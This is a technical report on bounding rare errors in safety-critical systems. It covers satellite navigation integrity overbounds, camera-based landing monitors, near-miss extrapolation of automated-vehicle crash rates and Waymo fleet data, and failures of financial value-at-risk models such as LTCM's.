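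Suppose an aircraft is descending through cloud and the crew want to rely on satellite guidance down to 200 feet (61 metres). Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Availability Integrity Monitoring for Multi-Constellation GNSS Navigation with Non-Gaussian Errors*, use a vertical alert limit of 35 metres for this kind of approach. The vertical error is a weighted sum of the range errors, s₁X₁ + … + sₙXₙ, with weights that depend on where the satellites are in the sky. If the range errors are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviations σᵢ, the vertical error has standard deviation

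σ_v = √(s₁²σ₁² + … + sₙ²σₙ²)

and the protection level is K·σ_v. For a δ of one in ten million, K is 5.33, because a Gaussian error is larger than 5.33 standard deviations, in one direction or the other, with that probability.

If σ_v is 6 metres, the protection level is 32 metres, which is below the alert limit, so the crew can continue. If a satellite then drops out of view and σ_v rises to 7 metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres, which is above the limit. The receiver flags the service as unavailable, and the crew must use another instrument or abandon the approach. A needlessly wide bound therefore makes the service unavailable more often, though it doesn't endanger the aircraft.

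### Why the bound must survive addition

Engineers study the error in each range separately, but the safety requirement applies to the position error, which combines the range errors. A bound that holds for each range error is useful only if it also holds for their sum.

A Gaussian that bounds only the tails of each range error may not bound the tails of their sum. Suppose a range error is 4 metres in one measurement in a hundred and zero otherwise. It never exceeds 5 metres, so a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one metre has more probability beyond 5 metres than the true error does. But two independent errors of this kind add up to 8 metres once in 10,000 measurements, while the sum of two such Gaussians reaches 8 metres less than once in a hundred million. As Rife and colleagues explain, large position errors can come from the whole distribution of range errors, not only from its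 tails.

Bruce DeCleene proposed the first bound that avoids this problem in 2000. Let F(x) be the probability that the true error is at most x, and F₀(x) the same for the bound. DeCleene's condition is

F₀(x) ≥ F(x) for x < 0, and F₀(x) ≤ F(x) for x ≥ 0

The bound assigns errors beyond any given size, in either direction, at least their true probability. If the errors are independent, and the distributions of the errors and bounds are all symmetric about zero with a single peak, the sum of the bounds also bounds the sum of the errors. When the bounds are Gaussian, their sum is Gaussian too, so the receiver needs only one number per satellite.

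### Inflating a standard deviation

No Gaussian can satisfy this condition at every x when the error is heavy-tailed, because the Gaussian's tail eventually falls below the true one, however large its standard deviation. In a modification called core bounding, the designer sets aside a small part of δ for errors of unlimited size. The Gaussian then has to cover the true distribution only down to a probability somewhat below the required level.

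Suppose 90% of range errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the other 10%, perhaps because of multipath, are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10 metres. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this mixture as a test case. A single Gaussian with the mixture's overall standard deviation, 3.3 metres, gives a limit of 17.6 metres for a δ of one in ten million, but the error exceeds this limit about once in 130 measurements.

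To find the inflation, the designer takes the error level that the mixture exceeds with a given probability and divides it by the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian exceeds with the same probability.

| Probability of a larger error, each side | Error level (m) | Gaussian standard deviations | Standard deviation needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 100 | 12.8 | 2.33 | 5.5 |
| one in 1,000 | 23.3 | 3.09 | 7.5 |
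| one in 100,000 | 37.2 | 4.26 | 8.7 |
| 5 in 100 million | 48.9 | 5.33 | 9.2 |
| 5 in 10 billion | 57.3 | 6.11 | 9.4 |

A δ of one in ten million allows 5 in 100 million on each side, so the designer needs a standard deviation of at least 9.2 metres, or 2.8 times the true one. The uncovered parts of the tails add up over several satellites, so a careful designer would use a slightly larger standard deviation, which has little downside here.

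A few thousand measurements would only be enough to check the first two rows. A Gaussian that covers the data down to one in 1,000, with a standard deviation of 7.5 metres, gives a limit of 40 metres for a δ of one in ten million. The error exceeds that limit about 60 times as often as intended. Li and colleagues' Gaussian bound has a standard deviation of 8.72 metres, which covers the mixture down to about one in 100,000 on each side. They use it with a δ of one in a billion, and a single range error would then exceed the limit about ten times as often as intended.

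The inflated standard deviation in this example can never exceed the 10 metres of the wider Gaussian, but for a power law it has no upper limit. At the same δ, the warehouse sensor's Student-t errors, which have three degrees of freedom, would need a standard deviation 30 times the true one.

### Lopsided errors

Real range errors are seldom symmetric, and DeCleene's result can fail for asymmetric errors. Suppose an error is zero half the time and otherwise the absolute value of a standard Gaussian. The standard Gaussian satisfies both of DeCleene's inequalities for this error, but the error is never negative and averages 0.4, so the sum of 100 such errors averages 40. The Gaussian bound gives the sum a standard deviation of 10, so a total above 40 should occur about three times in 100,000, but it occurs about half the time.

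Later methods drop the assumption of symmetry, at different costs.

- **Paired overbounding** uses a left and a right bound. The right bound must make errors above x at least as likely as they really are for every x, including negative ones, and the left bound mirrors it. This survives addition for any independent errors. But a Gaussian wide enough for a heavy right tail also produces too many large negative errors, so the designer has to shift it far to the right.
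- **Excess-mass overbounding** allows the bound to have a total probability above one. In one version, the bound's density is nowhere below the true density. The density of a sum is an integral of products of densities, none of them negative, so the inequality carries over to sums. The total masses multiply, though, and a mass of 1.1 for each of ten satellites becomes 2.6 for the position.
- **Two-step overbounding** first finds a pair of symmetric, single-peaked distributions that bound the errors, then covers only the outer half of each with a Gaussian. This needs a much smaller shift than paired Gaussians do, but the first step is a complicated optimisation.
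- **Wide-sense overbounding**, Maliet and colleagues' proposal, keeps DeCleene's two inequalities and multiplies the protection level by a factor that covers the worst possible asymmetry. At five standard deviations, the factor is 1.08 for five error sources, 1.26 for 20 and 1.84 for 100.

Rife and colleagues also describe moment overbounding, which bounds E[exp(sX)] instead of the probabilities. This method fails for heavy-tailed errors because that average is infinite, which is also why the sub-Gaussian proofs fail.

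Maliet and colleagues compared three of the methods on five days of data from a ground station in France. They divided each error by the standard deviation that an aviation standard assigns to it.

| Method | GPS shift | GPS standard deviation | Galileo shift | Galileo standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 4.90 | 3.80 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| Two-step | 1.60 | 5.63 | 0.20 | 2.32 |
| Wide-sense, before the extra factor | 0.23 | 4.83 | 0.16 | 2.06 |

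The three methods gave very similar protection levels for a δ of one in ten million, though the wide-sense method's was slightly lower than the others. All three needed Gaussians much wider than the standard's, but the standard describes receivers on aircraft rather than ground stations. Maliet and colleagues treated the five days of data as the true distribution, so their comparison shows how wide the bounds are but not whether they would hold at one in ten million.

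### The price of a Gaussian bound

A Gaussian wide enough for the far tail greatly overstates ordinary errors. Yan, Jin and colleagues measured this effect in a worldwide simulation based on recorded satellite errors. With GPS alone, Gaussian bounds gave vertical protection levels above 50 metres at most locations. Adding the European Galileo satellites raised the protection level above 60 metres, although more satellites usually give a more accurate position, because Galileo's clock and orbit errors had heavy tails and required very wide Gaussians. With non-Gaussian bounds and a new fault detector, the level stayed below 40 metres, and the service could operate normally more than 92% of the time with a 35-metre alert limit.

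One non-Gaussian option is to use a Gaussian for ordinary errors and a generalized Pareto distribution for the tails. The Inside GNSS magazine column *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* reports that this Gaussian-Pareto bound followed five years of errors between two reference stations much more closely than a single Gaussian did, and that it lowers the protection level. But Yan, Zhong and Hsu (2023) say in *Principal Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed Error Bounding* that nobody has proved the bound still holds when errors are added together, so they left it out of their comparison of protection levels.

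The Principal Gaussian overbound starts from a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to the data. It bounds ordinary errors using the narrower Gaussian and large errors using the wider one, then inflates both until they also cover the recorded errors. It has been proven that this bound still holds when errors are added together. On 57 minutes of data from a slightly built-up part of Hong Kong, with a δ of one in a billion, the average vertical protection level was 78.6% lower than with two-step Gaussians. The position error never exceeded either protection level and peaked at 6.4 metres.

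The Cauchy-Gaussian bound, which Li and colleagues presented in January 2026, uses a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution to bound ordinary errors, because it has a sharp peak, and a Gaussian to bound the tails. For simulated symmetric errors, the protection level was 15% lower on average than with a single Gaussian. On an hour of Hong Kong data, it was 48% lower than with two-step Gaussians and 21% lower than with an earlier non-Gaussian bound called NavDEN.

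These savings are useful only if the bounds hold. By the 3/n rule, an hour of measurements taken once a second can support a failure probability no lower than about one in 1,200, even if the measurements were independent. At a δ of one in a billion, whether a bound holds depends on how the method extends the tail beyond the data. NavDEN was tighter than the Cauchy-Gaussian bound for errors between 2 and 11 metres, but wider below 2 metres and beyond 12 metres. Part of the 21% saving over NavDEN may therefore come from assuming a lighter far tail, and an hour of data isn't enough to tell which assumption is right.

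### What the bounds rest on besides data

Longer records help show how heavy the tail is. Yan, Zhong and Hsu examined errors between two reference stations near Minneapolis, for satellites 30 to 35 degrees above the horizon. The largest error was 7.12 metres in one month and 8.64 metres in a year, an increase of 21%. If the tail were a power law with an index of 3, twelve times as much data would typically have made the largest error 2.3 times as big. One pair of maxima is weak evidence, but it suggests that the tail of these errors is lighter than that power law.

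Engineers can use what they know about the physical causes of errors to divide the data. Signals from satellites low in the sky are more exposed to multipath, and in the same year of data, the errors for satellites at elevations of 60 to 65 degrees were not noticeably heavy-tailed. Grouping errors by elevation lets engineers use narrow bounds for high satellites and wide bounds for low ones. The warehouse engineers could group their robot's errors in a similar way if the robot could detect when low sun was hitting the lens.

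The proofs also require errors to be independent between satellites. Inside GNSS calls this assumption "virtually never true", because neighbouring signals pass through similar air and reflect off the same surroundings. It adds that engineers need considerable judgement to decide which data are representative, and that in practice they can only assert that the conditions for a guaranteed bound hold. Bounds on single measurements don't automatically carry over to positions that a receiver calculates from a series of measurements. *Robust Modeling of GNSS Orbit and Clock Error Dynamics* explains that for these positions, engineers must also model how clock and orbit errors change over time.

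An overbound describes errors when the equipment is working, so it doesn't cover faults such as a sudden jump in a satellite's clock. Fault monitoring covers some of these. A receiver that gets signals from more satellites than it needs can leave one out, predict the range to it from the other measurements, and compare the prediction with the measured range. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) is based on this idea, although some versions test all the ranges together.

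The protection level must also cover faults that the check misses. For each fault, the engineer multiplies its probability by the probability that the fault, if it occurs, causes a position error above the protection level without triggering the alarm. These products, plus the risk in the fault-free case and an allowance for unmonitored combinations of faults, must add up to at most δ. Suppose a certain satellite fault has a probability of one in 100,000 during an approach, and one in a thousand such faults is dangerous and undetected. This fault contributes one in 100 million to the total. By the 3/n rule, about 300,000 independent approaches without the fault would support the one-in-100,000 figure, whereas directly confirming a δ of one in ten million would take 30 million approaches.

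The multiplication gives a reliable result only if the list of faults is complete. Older versions of RAIM usually assume that at most one satellite is faulty at a time. But Yan, Jin and colleagues report that between 28 May and 2 June 2002, an incorrect atmospheric correction caused errors of up to 16 metres on several GPS satellites at once. Newer versions include simultaneous faults, but they still need a probability for each combination.

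### Landing by camera

Researchers have recently tried to apply this approach to neural networks that help aircraft land by recognising the runway in a camera image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that locates the four corners of the runway and gives each coordinate a Gaussian uncertainty. A second program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners. If none fits well, the system rejects the image.

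The check works well for some gross errors. In one case, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. When Valentin and colleagues simulated this mistake across their validation images, the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. But estimating the aircraft's position and orientation takes six of the eight coordinates that the four corners provide, which leaves little redundancy. If all the corners shift together in a way that matches another possible position, the check can't detect the error. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as pixel errors become more correlated. A network's errors at the four corners may well be correlated, since the same glare or haze affects the whole image.

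The Gaussian assumption also has much weaker support than a satellite overbound. Valentin and colleagues justify it by the central limit theorem and by good calibration on 1,261 validation images, and they suggest widening the standard deviations by about 20% for safety-critical use. Those images contain about 10,000 corner coordinates, which would provide little evidence about errors rarer than one in 3,000 even if they were all independent. The 20% widening corrects the network's general overconfidence, while the mixture of range errors had to be inflated by 180% to cover its tail. The researchers also call for further tests on real-world images.

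*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing protection level for all three position coordinates and all three angles, allowing for undetected faults. The paper models normal pixel errors as Gaussian and treats any departure from that model as a fault. The fault probabilities must then account for the heavy tail, so the engineer must know how often the network will, for example, mistake a taxiway for a runway edge at airports and in weather that weren't in its training data. Without a record of such mistakes, a precise protection level may rest on guessed fault probabilities.

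Conformal prediction doesn't assume that errors are Gaussian. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) use it in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* to enlarge the box that a network draws around the runway, so that the box contains the runway with a chosen probability. But at a δ of one in ten million, the standard method would need about ten million images exchangeable with those from future landings. Bruvik and colleagues add that such methods don't divide δ among possible faults or compare the result with an alert limit.

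Fault monitoring is harder for images too. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the aircraft is within its permitted operating conditions, the second looks for images unlike the training data, and the third tries to detect the network's own mistakes. Only the third is designed to catch a network's failure on a familiar-looking image in permitted weather. Monitors of this kind usually learn from examples of the network's behaviour, so engineers would have to establish how often the monitors miss a dangerous error before using them to help justify a δ of one in ten million.

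## Estimating crash rates of automated vehicles from near misses

Automated cars already drive millions of miles a week, so their developers can collect the record of mistakes that camera-based landing systems still lack. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that even a large fleet has very few. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate crash rates from near misses, which happen far more often. They fit a tail distribution to the near misses and extrapolate to collisions.

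### How far a car has to drive

The zero-failure count works for miles as well as trials. Suppose crashes are independent and happen at a constant rate. To show with confidence 1−β that this rate is at most A per mile, a car must cover this distance without a crash:

D = ln(1/β)/A

The research organisation RAND applied this method to fatal crashes in 2016, using a rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate of automated cars to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, confirms. About 96 people would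 die over that distance at the human rate.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. Its worked example is an automatic braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason, and it asks for only 67% confidence. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, calculate that 99% confidence would require 4.6 times the distance. (By the formula, the increase from 67% is 4.2-fold. It is 4.6-fold from 63%, the confidence at which D is exactly 1/A.)

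A stricter test also rejects more good cars. A car with half the acceptable crash rate has only a 10% chance of passing the zero-failure test at 99% confidence. If it fails, the engineers can't extend the test until the average crash rate looks better, because each extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass by luck.

*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that regulators need proof only that an automated car is unlikely to be much more dangerous than a human driver, not that it is slightly safer. This standard requires fewer miles, but ruling out a death rate twice the human one still takes about 137 million miles without a death, far more than a developer can drive before each software release.

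### From a near miss to a collision

To extrapolate from near misses to crashes, researchers need a measure that has a known value at a collision. They usually use time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. It is two seconds for a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second, and zero when the cars touch.

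Researchers take the shortest time to collision in each encounter and keep the encounters in which it falls below a threshold u. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which it falls below u. Under the fit, the probability that one of these close encounters ends in a collision is

(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Multiplying this by the number of close encounters in a year gives the expected number of crashes.

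If u is 1.4 seconds, σ is 0.41 seconds and ξ is −0.28, about one close encounter in 70,000 ends in a collision. A junction with 100 close encounters a day would have a crash about every two years, but a few weeks of video would contain enough encounters to fit the tail.

But the estimated crash probability is very sensitive to ξ. With σ unchanged, a ξ of −0.26 raises it to one in 4,500. A ξ of −0.30 makes it zero, because a fitted tail with negative ξ has an end point, which here is 0.03 seconds, just short of a collision. An estimate of ξ from 100 close encounters would typically be off by about 0.07.

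The choice of scale also determines whether the tail is heavy. An engineer could measure danger by one divided by the time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous. If the times near zero are spread roughly evenly, this quantity has a power-law tail with an index of 1, and a collision corresponds to an infinite value. The same encounters therefore give a quite different fitted tail, with quite different errors.

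### Predicted and recorded crashes

Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others, who fitted extreme value distributions to measures of danger from ordinary driving. Their estimated collision probabilities agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a zero-failure test. But the estimates depended strongly on which measure the researchers chose and how they fitted the distributions.

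In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tried the method on simulated human traffic. They simulated the morning peak hour at five junctions in Leeds, five times each, with a driver model trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They fitted the tail separately to each simulated hour and averaged the predictions, and also fitted it once to all five hours pooled. They compared the predictions with police records of crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. The table gives crashes per year at four of the junctions.

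| Junction | Recorded (95% interval) | Predicted, separate fits | Predicted, pooled fit | Crashes in the simulation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

At the fifth junction, both predictions fell within the interval, so the separate fits were within it at all five junctions and the pooled fits at three. An older rule-based driver model, run with its default settings, gave only zeros and invalid fits.

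The success of the separate fits is weak evidence that they predict crash rates well. The five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all of them. At junction b, the two ways of fitting the same simulated encounters gave predictions that differed by a factor of about 180.

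The published formula also seems to omit a factor. It multiplies the probability for one close encounter by the number of observation periods in a year, but not by the number of close encounters in each period. The pooled predictions are roughly the size that this formula gives. If a fit used 50 close encounters, multiplying by that number would make the prediction 50 times as large. The formula also treats every hour of the year as a weekday morning peak, which makes the prediction too high. The agreement with the police records may therefore be partly luck.

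Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, used paths recorded by automated vehicles at 28 sites along a boulevard in Miami. They included near misses with kerbs and central reservations as well as with other vehicles. They tested how well their model ranked situations by risk, and it scored from 0.75 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can rank well and still get the crash rate badly wrong, since multiplying every probability by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged.

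Betschinske and colleagues nonetheless call the approach very promising, but they found no agreed criteria for choosing a near-miss measure and could not say in general whether the conditions of extreme value theory hold. They also concluded that none of the alternatives they reviewed can fully replace road driving. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, likewise find that no single measure is valid everywhere. For example, the simplest form of time to collision works for cars following one another but not for cars whose paths cross. They warn that a sensor can do well on standard detection tests and still lose track of vehicles or confuse one with another too often for near-miss analysis. Such mistakes can create false near misses, and a few of these among the smallest times to collision could change the fitted tail a great deal.

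### Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

Extrapolation assumes that a crash is a more extreme version of a near miss. This is plausible when a driver brakes a little late behind a slowing car, since braking even later would cause a collision, but less plausible when the driver never brakes.

Suppose an automated car brakes with at least a second to spare for every pedestrian it recognises, but fails to recognise one in ten million. A record of a million encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such failure. If it contains none, its times to collision would suggest that the car can't hit anyone, so the tail is hidden here too.

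In the Leeds simulation, the learned driver model produced fairly realistic near misses, measured by time to collision, but very unrealistic crashes. At junction d it crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, while the police recorded eight crashes in three years. Liu and colleagues attribute this to training data that contain many near misses and almost no crashes.

Other drivers cause some severe crashes with almost no warning. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sent to the US road safety regulator. A speeding SUV hit a Waymo from behind as it waited at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver was seriously injured. Another report in The Machine Record describes an SUV that crossed three lanes at high speed in Los Angeles and hit a Waymo head-on. A Waymo's following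 distance is poor evidence of how often such crashes happen.

Automated cars also crash in different ways from human drivers. Waymo compared its fleet's 66 crashes in which an airbag deployed with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. Crashes between vehicles at junctions make up more than half of the human total but only 11 of Waymo's 66. Front-to-rear collisions make up about 13% of the human total and 42% of Waymo's. A relation between near misses and crashes that researchers have checked on human drivers may therefore not hold for an automated fleet.

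One solution is a separate measure for each cause. For missed pedestrians, engineers could record how much time was left for braking when the car first recognised each one, and extrapolate to estimate how often it would recognise one too late. For false braking, Betschinske and colleagues describe similar proposals to measure how close the system came to braking when it shouldn't have. These measures usually need data from inside the car's software, and they cover only causes that somebody has already thought of.

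### Surprises that testing does not reach

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that there may be too many causes to find. He compares two imaginary worlds in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise they see.

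| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Times each kind appears, on average | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds never seen | almost none | 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

In the second scenario, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes make the car only 1% safer. Halving the rate of surprises this way would take about 69 billion miles of testing.

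Koopman uses "heavy tail" to mean a long list of rare kinds of event, each very unlikely, whose combined probability is large. In the rest of this report, the term refers to the size of errors in one measured quantity, such as distance. Either kind of tail can occur without the other, since a single cause can give a sensor heavy-tailed errors, and a long list of rare events can consist entirely of minor bumps.

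The two problems need different evidence. Extreme value theory can extrapolate the size of an error because errors can be ordered by size, but kinds of surprise have no such order. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person touching a stop sign. If the sign is fixed to the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. Every part of the scene is ordinary, and no amount of data on wet roads would help a car handle it.

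The long list makes it hard to fix a car but not to measure how safe it is. After a thousand surprises, developers would know the overall rate to within about 6%, with 95% confidence, whether there were 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. They could also tell which was the case. With 100 kinds, nearly every surprise would be a repeat, while with 100,000, about 99% would be of a kind seen only once. The share of surprises whose kind has been seen only once estimates the chance that the next one will be of a new kind, and developers could publish it along with their crash rates.

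Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and they assume that each fix removes exactly one kind of surprise. A learned system might generalise, so that training on one unusual vehicle helps with others. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, which summarises a paper by Koopman, accepts that developers can use the surprises they find to imagine related ones. But retraining can also fail to fix the problem it targets. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

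Since no developer can find every surprise in advance, Koopman thinks robotaxis will depend on remote human assistants for a long time. The car must then detect when it needs help, but machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't learned about.

### The record of driverless fleets

Driverless fleets now provide much more evidence than test drives did. By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 94% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the distance had reached 271 million miles in the September update, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated ten years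 earlier.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher. Total crashes can still rise as a fleet grows. In Los Angeles, they tripled while the rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

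Waymo's 94% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. The 95% interval for the expected number of Waymo crashes runs from about 0.6 to 9. Even nine would be less than a fifth of the human figure, so the reduction is well supported for the fleet as a whole. The evidence is much weaker for single cities. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but Waymo (2026) calculates that a typical human driver would have had only about 1.2 over the same miles. A driver with that crash rate would have had a 30% chance of having none.

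Waymo's injury crashes also don't seem to be more severe than those of human drivers. About 2% of Waymo's were serious, compared with about 6% for the human benchmark, although the 2% is based on the same three crashes.

There is less evidence about deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Anis and colleagues give the US death rate for 2023 as 1.26 per 100 million miles. Showing a rate below this with 95% confidence takes 238 million miles with no deaths, 376 million with one and 500 million with two. Deaths also occur in crashes that the automated car did little to cause. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August, in which another car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's crash rates and the human benchmark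 both include crashes regardless of fault.

These distances are also only rough, because the national rate includes motorways, which Waymo leaves out of its comparison, and is measured in deaths per mile, while Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes.

Waymo has also studied fatal crashes without waiting for its own cars to have them. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

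The past record supports a forecast only if the cars and roads stay much the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Another message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* agrees that assuming no change is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a best case. If a company's miles are too few even when every one of them counts, its claim is certainly too strong. Waymo's comparison comes from surface streets in cities with little snow, so it is weak evidence about motorways or winter in Minneapolis.

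A fleet's crashes may not be independent. Thousands of cars run the same software, and a faulty update or a citywide power cut could put many of them in danger on the same day. Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent, so they omit this risk. The number of crashes from one such event could have a heavy tail even if the severity of single crashes does not, and a fleet that has never had such an event has almost no data on that tail.

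Fleet operators could properly test near-miss extrapolation. Waymo, for example, has detailed sensor records of both its near misses and its crashes. It could fit a tail distribution to the near misses from its first 50 million miles, publish a prediction of the number of injury crashes in the next 170 million, and compare it with the more than 100 that occurred. That would be far stronger evidence than 17 crashes at five junctions, though it would not test estimates of the fatal crash rate.

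## Failures of financial risk models

Banks can check a forecast of large losses every trading day, and many have done so since the 1990s. Their usual measure, value at risk (VaR), has the same form as the warehouse robot's guarantee. If L is the loss on a portfolio over a day or a month, the VaR is the smallest limit v for which

P(L > v) ≤ δ

The limit v is a margin measured in money instead of centimetres. Banks usually set δ at 1% or 5%. For Gaussian losses with mean zero, a δ of 1% puts v at 2.33 standard deviations. *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009) gives the example of a weekly VaR of $50 million at 1%, which means the portfolio is expected to lose more than $50 million in about one week in a hundred.

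As with the robot's sensor, the shape of the tail matters little when δ is this large. The larger errors come from a wrong standard deviation, or from using the same bell curve to estimate the probability of much bigger losses.

VaR also puts no limit on the losses beyond v. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst δ of cases, which is the VaR plus the average overshoot. At δ = 1%, expected shortfall is 2.67 standard deviations for a Gaussian, 15% above the VaR, and 4.04 for a Student-t with three degrees of freedom, 54% above the VaR.

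### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors and institutions. According to MacKenzie's *Arbitrage*, its leaders included John Meriwether, widely seen as the best bond trader of his generation, and the finance theorists Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes. The fund often bought one security and sold a similar one, betting that the gap between their prices would narrow. Because each bet earned little, LTCM borrowed heavily. In August 1998 it held over $125 billion in assets, more than 25 times its capital at the start of the year.

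Rahl reports in *Value-at-Risk* that LTCM told its investors to expect a standard deviation of $45 million a day and $206 million a month. The monthly figure is the daily one multiplied by √21, which is correct if a month has 21 trading days with independent results. If losses are Gaussian and δ is 1%, the limits are $105 million a day and $480 million a month. The table compares some of the fund's 1998 losses with these figures, ignoring any expected profit.

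| Period | Loss ($ million) | Standard deviations | Expected frequency under the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 310 | 1.5 | one month in 15 |
| June | 450 | 2.2 | one month in 69 |
| August | 1,800 | 8.7 | once in 70 quadrillion years |
| 21 August alone | 550 | 12.2 | once in 3 × 10³¹ years |

Both early losses were within the monthly limit, but their total was 2.6 times the standard deviation for a two-month period, and a loss that large should happen in only about one such period in 220. On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world rushed into the safest assets, and the price gaps that LTCM had bet on widened instead of narrowing. The fund's positions were too large to sell quickly without pushing prices further against it. On 23 September, fourteen financial firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of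 the fund. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US General Accounting Office, says that the fund lost over 90% of its capital and that the Federal Reserve arranged the rescue because it feared the effects of a rapid sale on other markets.

Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management*, concludes that the fund severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and its risks were concentrated. It held positions in many countries, but many of those positions were versions of the same bet.

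Concentration alone can produce an error of this size, even if no single bet has a heavy tail. If a fund treats its 100 equal bets as independent, it calculates a standard deviation for the total that is 10 times that of a single bet. If every pair of bets actually has a correlation of 0.3, the correct multiple is 55. With this larger standard deviation, LTCM's August loss would be only 1.6 standard deviations, and a Gaussian model would predict a loss greater than that about one month in 17. If the correlation is near zero in calm months and rises only in a crisis, records from calm months do not reveal the risk, just as the engineers could not learn about low sun from tests on cloudy days.

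The problem is worse for longer forecasts. Jorion cites research finding little evidence that anyone can predict volatility more than ten days ahead, and LTCM needed far longer than that to sell its positions.

### A loss of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares lost large sums within days. One of them belonged to Goldman Sachs, and the bank's finance chief, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Some commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

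*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how long one would have to wait for such a loss if daily losses were Gaussian. The table gives the paper's results for a year of 250 trading days, and adds the same calculation for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

| Standard deviations | Gaussian: once in | Student-t: once in |
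|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 4 | 126 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years | 6.6 years |
| 8 | 6.4 trillion years | 10 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

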